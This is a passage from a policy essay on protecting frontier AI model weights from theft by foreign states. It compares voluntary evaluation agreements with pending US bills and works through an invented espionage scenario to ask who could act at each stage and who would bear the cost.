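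The best argument for agreements is that they work faster than rules. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, whereas TSA still hadn't finished its permanent pipeline rule five years after the Colonial attack. Officials can also revise an agreement when the technology changes.

But evaluating a model is different from inspecting the network that holds its weights, so a developer can pass every test and still have poor security. A company that signed up voluntarily can also refuse to go further. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* itself argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

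The administration's position has also become harder to describe. By September the president had called for an AI czar and an "AI Force" but given few details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the administration's new framework for AI models a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. An unpublished licensing system has some of the drawbacks of regulation but lacks its main advantage, that every company knows what it has to do.

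### Bills before Congress

Several bills would affect how developers protect their weights, although they differ greatly in what they ask.

| Bill | What it would mean for weights | Binding on developers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | The NSA writes a guide to protecting AI systems | No | Introduced |
| Senate bill of 2025 | Developers hand over weights on request to a federal programme | Yes | Introduced |
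| Great American AI Act | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and auditors check | Yes | Draft, June 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Developers give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release | Yes | Introduced 21 July 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | The government writes standards against distillation | No | Announced October 2026 |

Arnold welcomed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act as a first step. The NSA guide it calls for would cover insider threats and counterintelligence as well as model weights, according to PYMNTS, and the agency would report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days. ExecutiveGov adds that the guide would recommend ways to keep foreign powers out of advanced systems. The guide would be a public good, since every developer could use it, but companies would not have to follow it.

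The Great American AI Act goes further. Roll Call reported that licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Like California's law, which it might override, the draft would make developers describe their security, so its value against attacks by foreign states would depend on how strictly the auditors judged whether that security was adequate.

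Under Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, companies that failed to give the NSA their model's weights would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the bill. Having the weights could let the NSA look for dangers before the public did. But each additional copy could be stolen, and the government's own breaches show that an agency isn't necessarily a safe place to keep one. Officials could avoid creating another copy by testing the model on the developer's machines.

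Its timing also weakens it as a protection against theft. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that the most serious risk is the theft of models that developers use internally and haven't released. A duty that begins 21 days before release could miss months when a state would most want to steal the model.

A broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. A bill in the previous Congress would have set binding cybersecurity standards for frontier developers, with penalties, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

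### An invented theft

An invented case shows how much the choice between these positions matters. A foreign intelligence service pays a heavily indebted engineer at a frontier developer to tell it which outside company maintains some of the developer's systems. The service breaks into that supplier, uses the supplier's access to enter the developer's network, and copies the weights of a model over several weeks. It then runs the model in its own country to look for flaws in other countries' software.

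Neuberger didn't specify what the law should require, so the example assumes that binding duties mean a security standard that developers must meet at their own expense, with inspections and fines. Military-grade protection means Arnold's highest tier, with the government sharing the cost.

| Stage | Position | Who could act | With what authority | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting the engineer | Binding duties | The developer screens and monitors staff, and the FBI investigates foreign spies | Employment contracts, existing criminal law | The developer for screening, taxpayers for the FBI |
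| | Military-grade | The government vets the engineer and keeps checking him | A new law on clearances for AI staff | Mostly taxpayers |
| Entering through the supplier | Binding duties | The developer limits the supplier's access | The contract between them | The developer |
| | Military-grade | Government auditors can reject the supplier | A new law or a partnership agreement | Both |
| Copying the weights | Binding duties | The developer's security staff cut the connection | The developer owns the network | The developer, plus a fine if it fell short |
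| | Military-grade | The same staff, perhaps on officials' orders | Ownership, and security rules for the site | Both |
| Running the model abroad | Either | The government imposes sanctions, brings charges or disrupts the operation | Existing national security and criminal law | Taxpayers, and whoever the model harms |

The positions differ most at the beginning. Under binding duties, the developer might notice that the engineer was looking at files he didn't need, but it wouldn't know about his foreign contacts. The FBI might be following the foreign officer without knowing whom he was meeting. Government vetting could connect the two, especially if officials kept checking after they had granted a clearance. Vetting would also exclude some talented engineers who had done nothing wrong.

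Military-grade rules might not stop the attack at the supplier. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way to others, even though the US government was determined to protect the aircraft. Arnold himself warns that AI data centres use Chinese parts that no other supplier makes. If binding duties did not also cover suppliers, the outcome would depend on the developer's contract with the supplier.

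Under either binding duties or military-grade protection, the developer's own staff have the best chance of stopping thieves while they are copying the weights. A limit on how fast data can leave would give the staff more time. The two arrangements differ in how blame would be assigned after a theft. With binding duties, inspectors would decide whether the developer had met the standard. With military-grade protection, officials would have approved the building, the staff and the supplier, so the developer could say it had followed their instructions. The government would then share the blame for a failure and might be reluctant to publicise it.

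Once the model is running abroad, the developer can't switch it off under either position, but the government has a few options left. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on published models if they apply at the right points, and the same may be true of stolen ones. The foreign state needs powerful chips to run the model for many users, and the United States can try to restrict its supply of them.

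The government can do none of this unless it knows about the theft. Officials at a military-grade site would probably learn of it when the developer did. A law that imposes binding duties would need its own reporting rule, because California's applies only if the theft has already led to death or injury.
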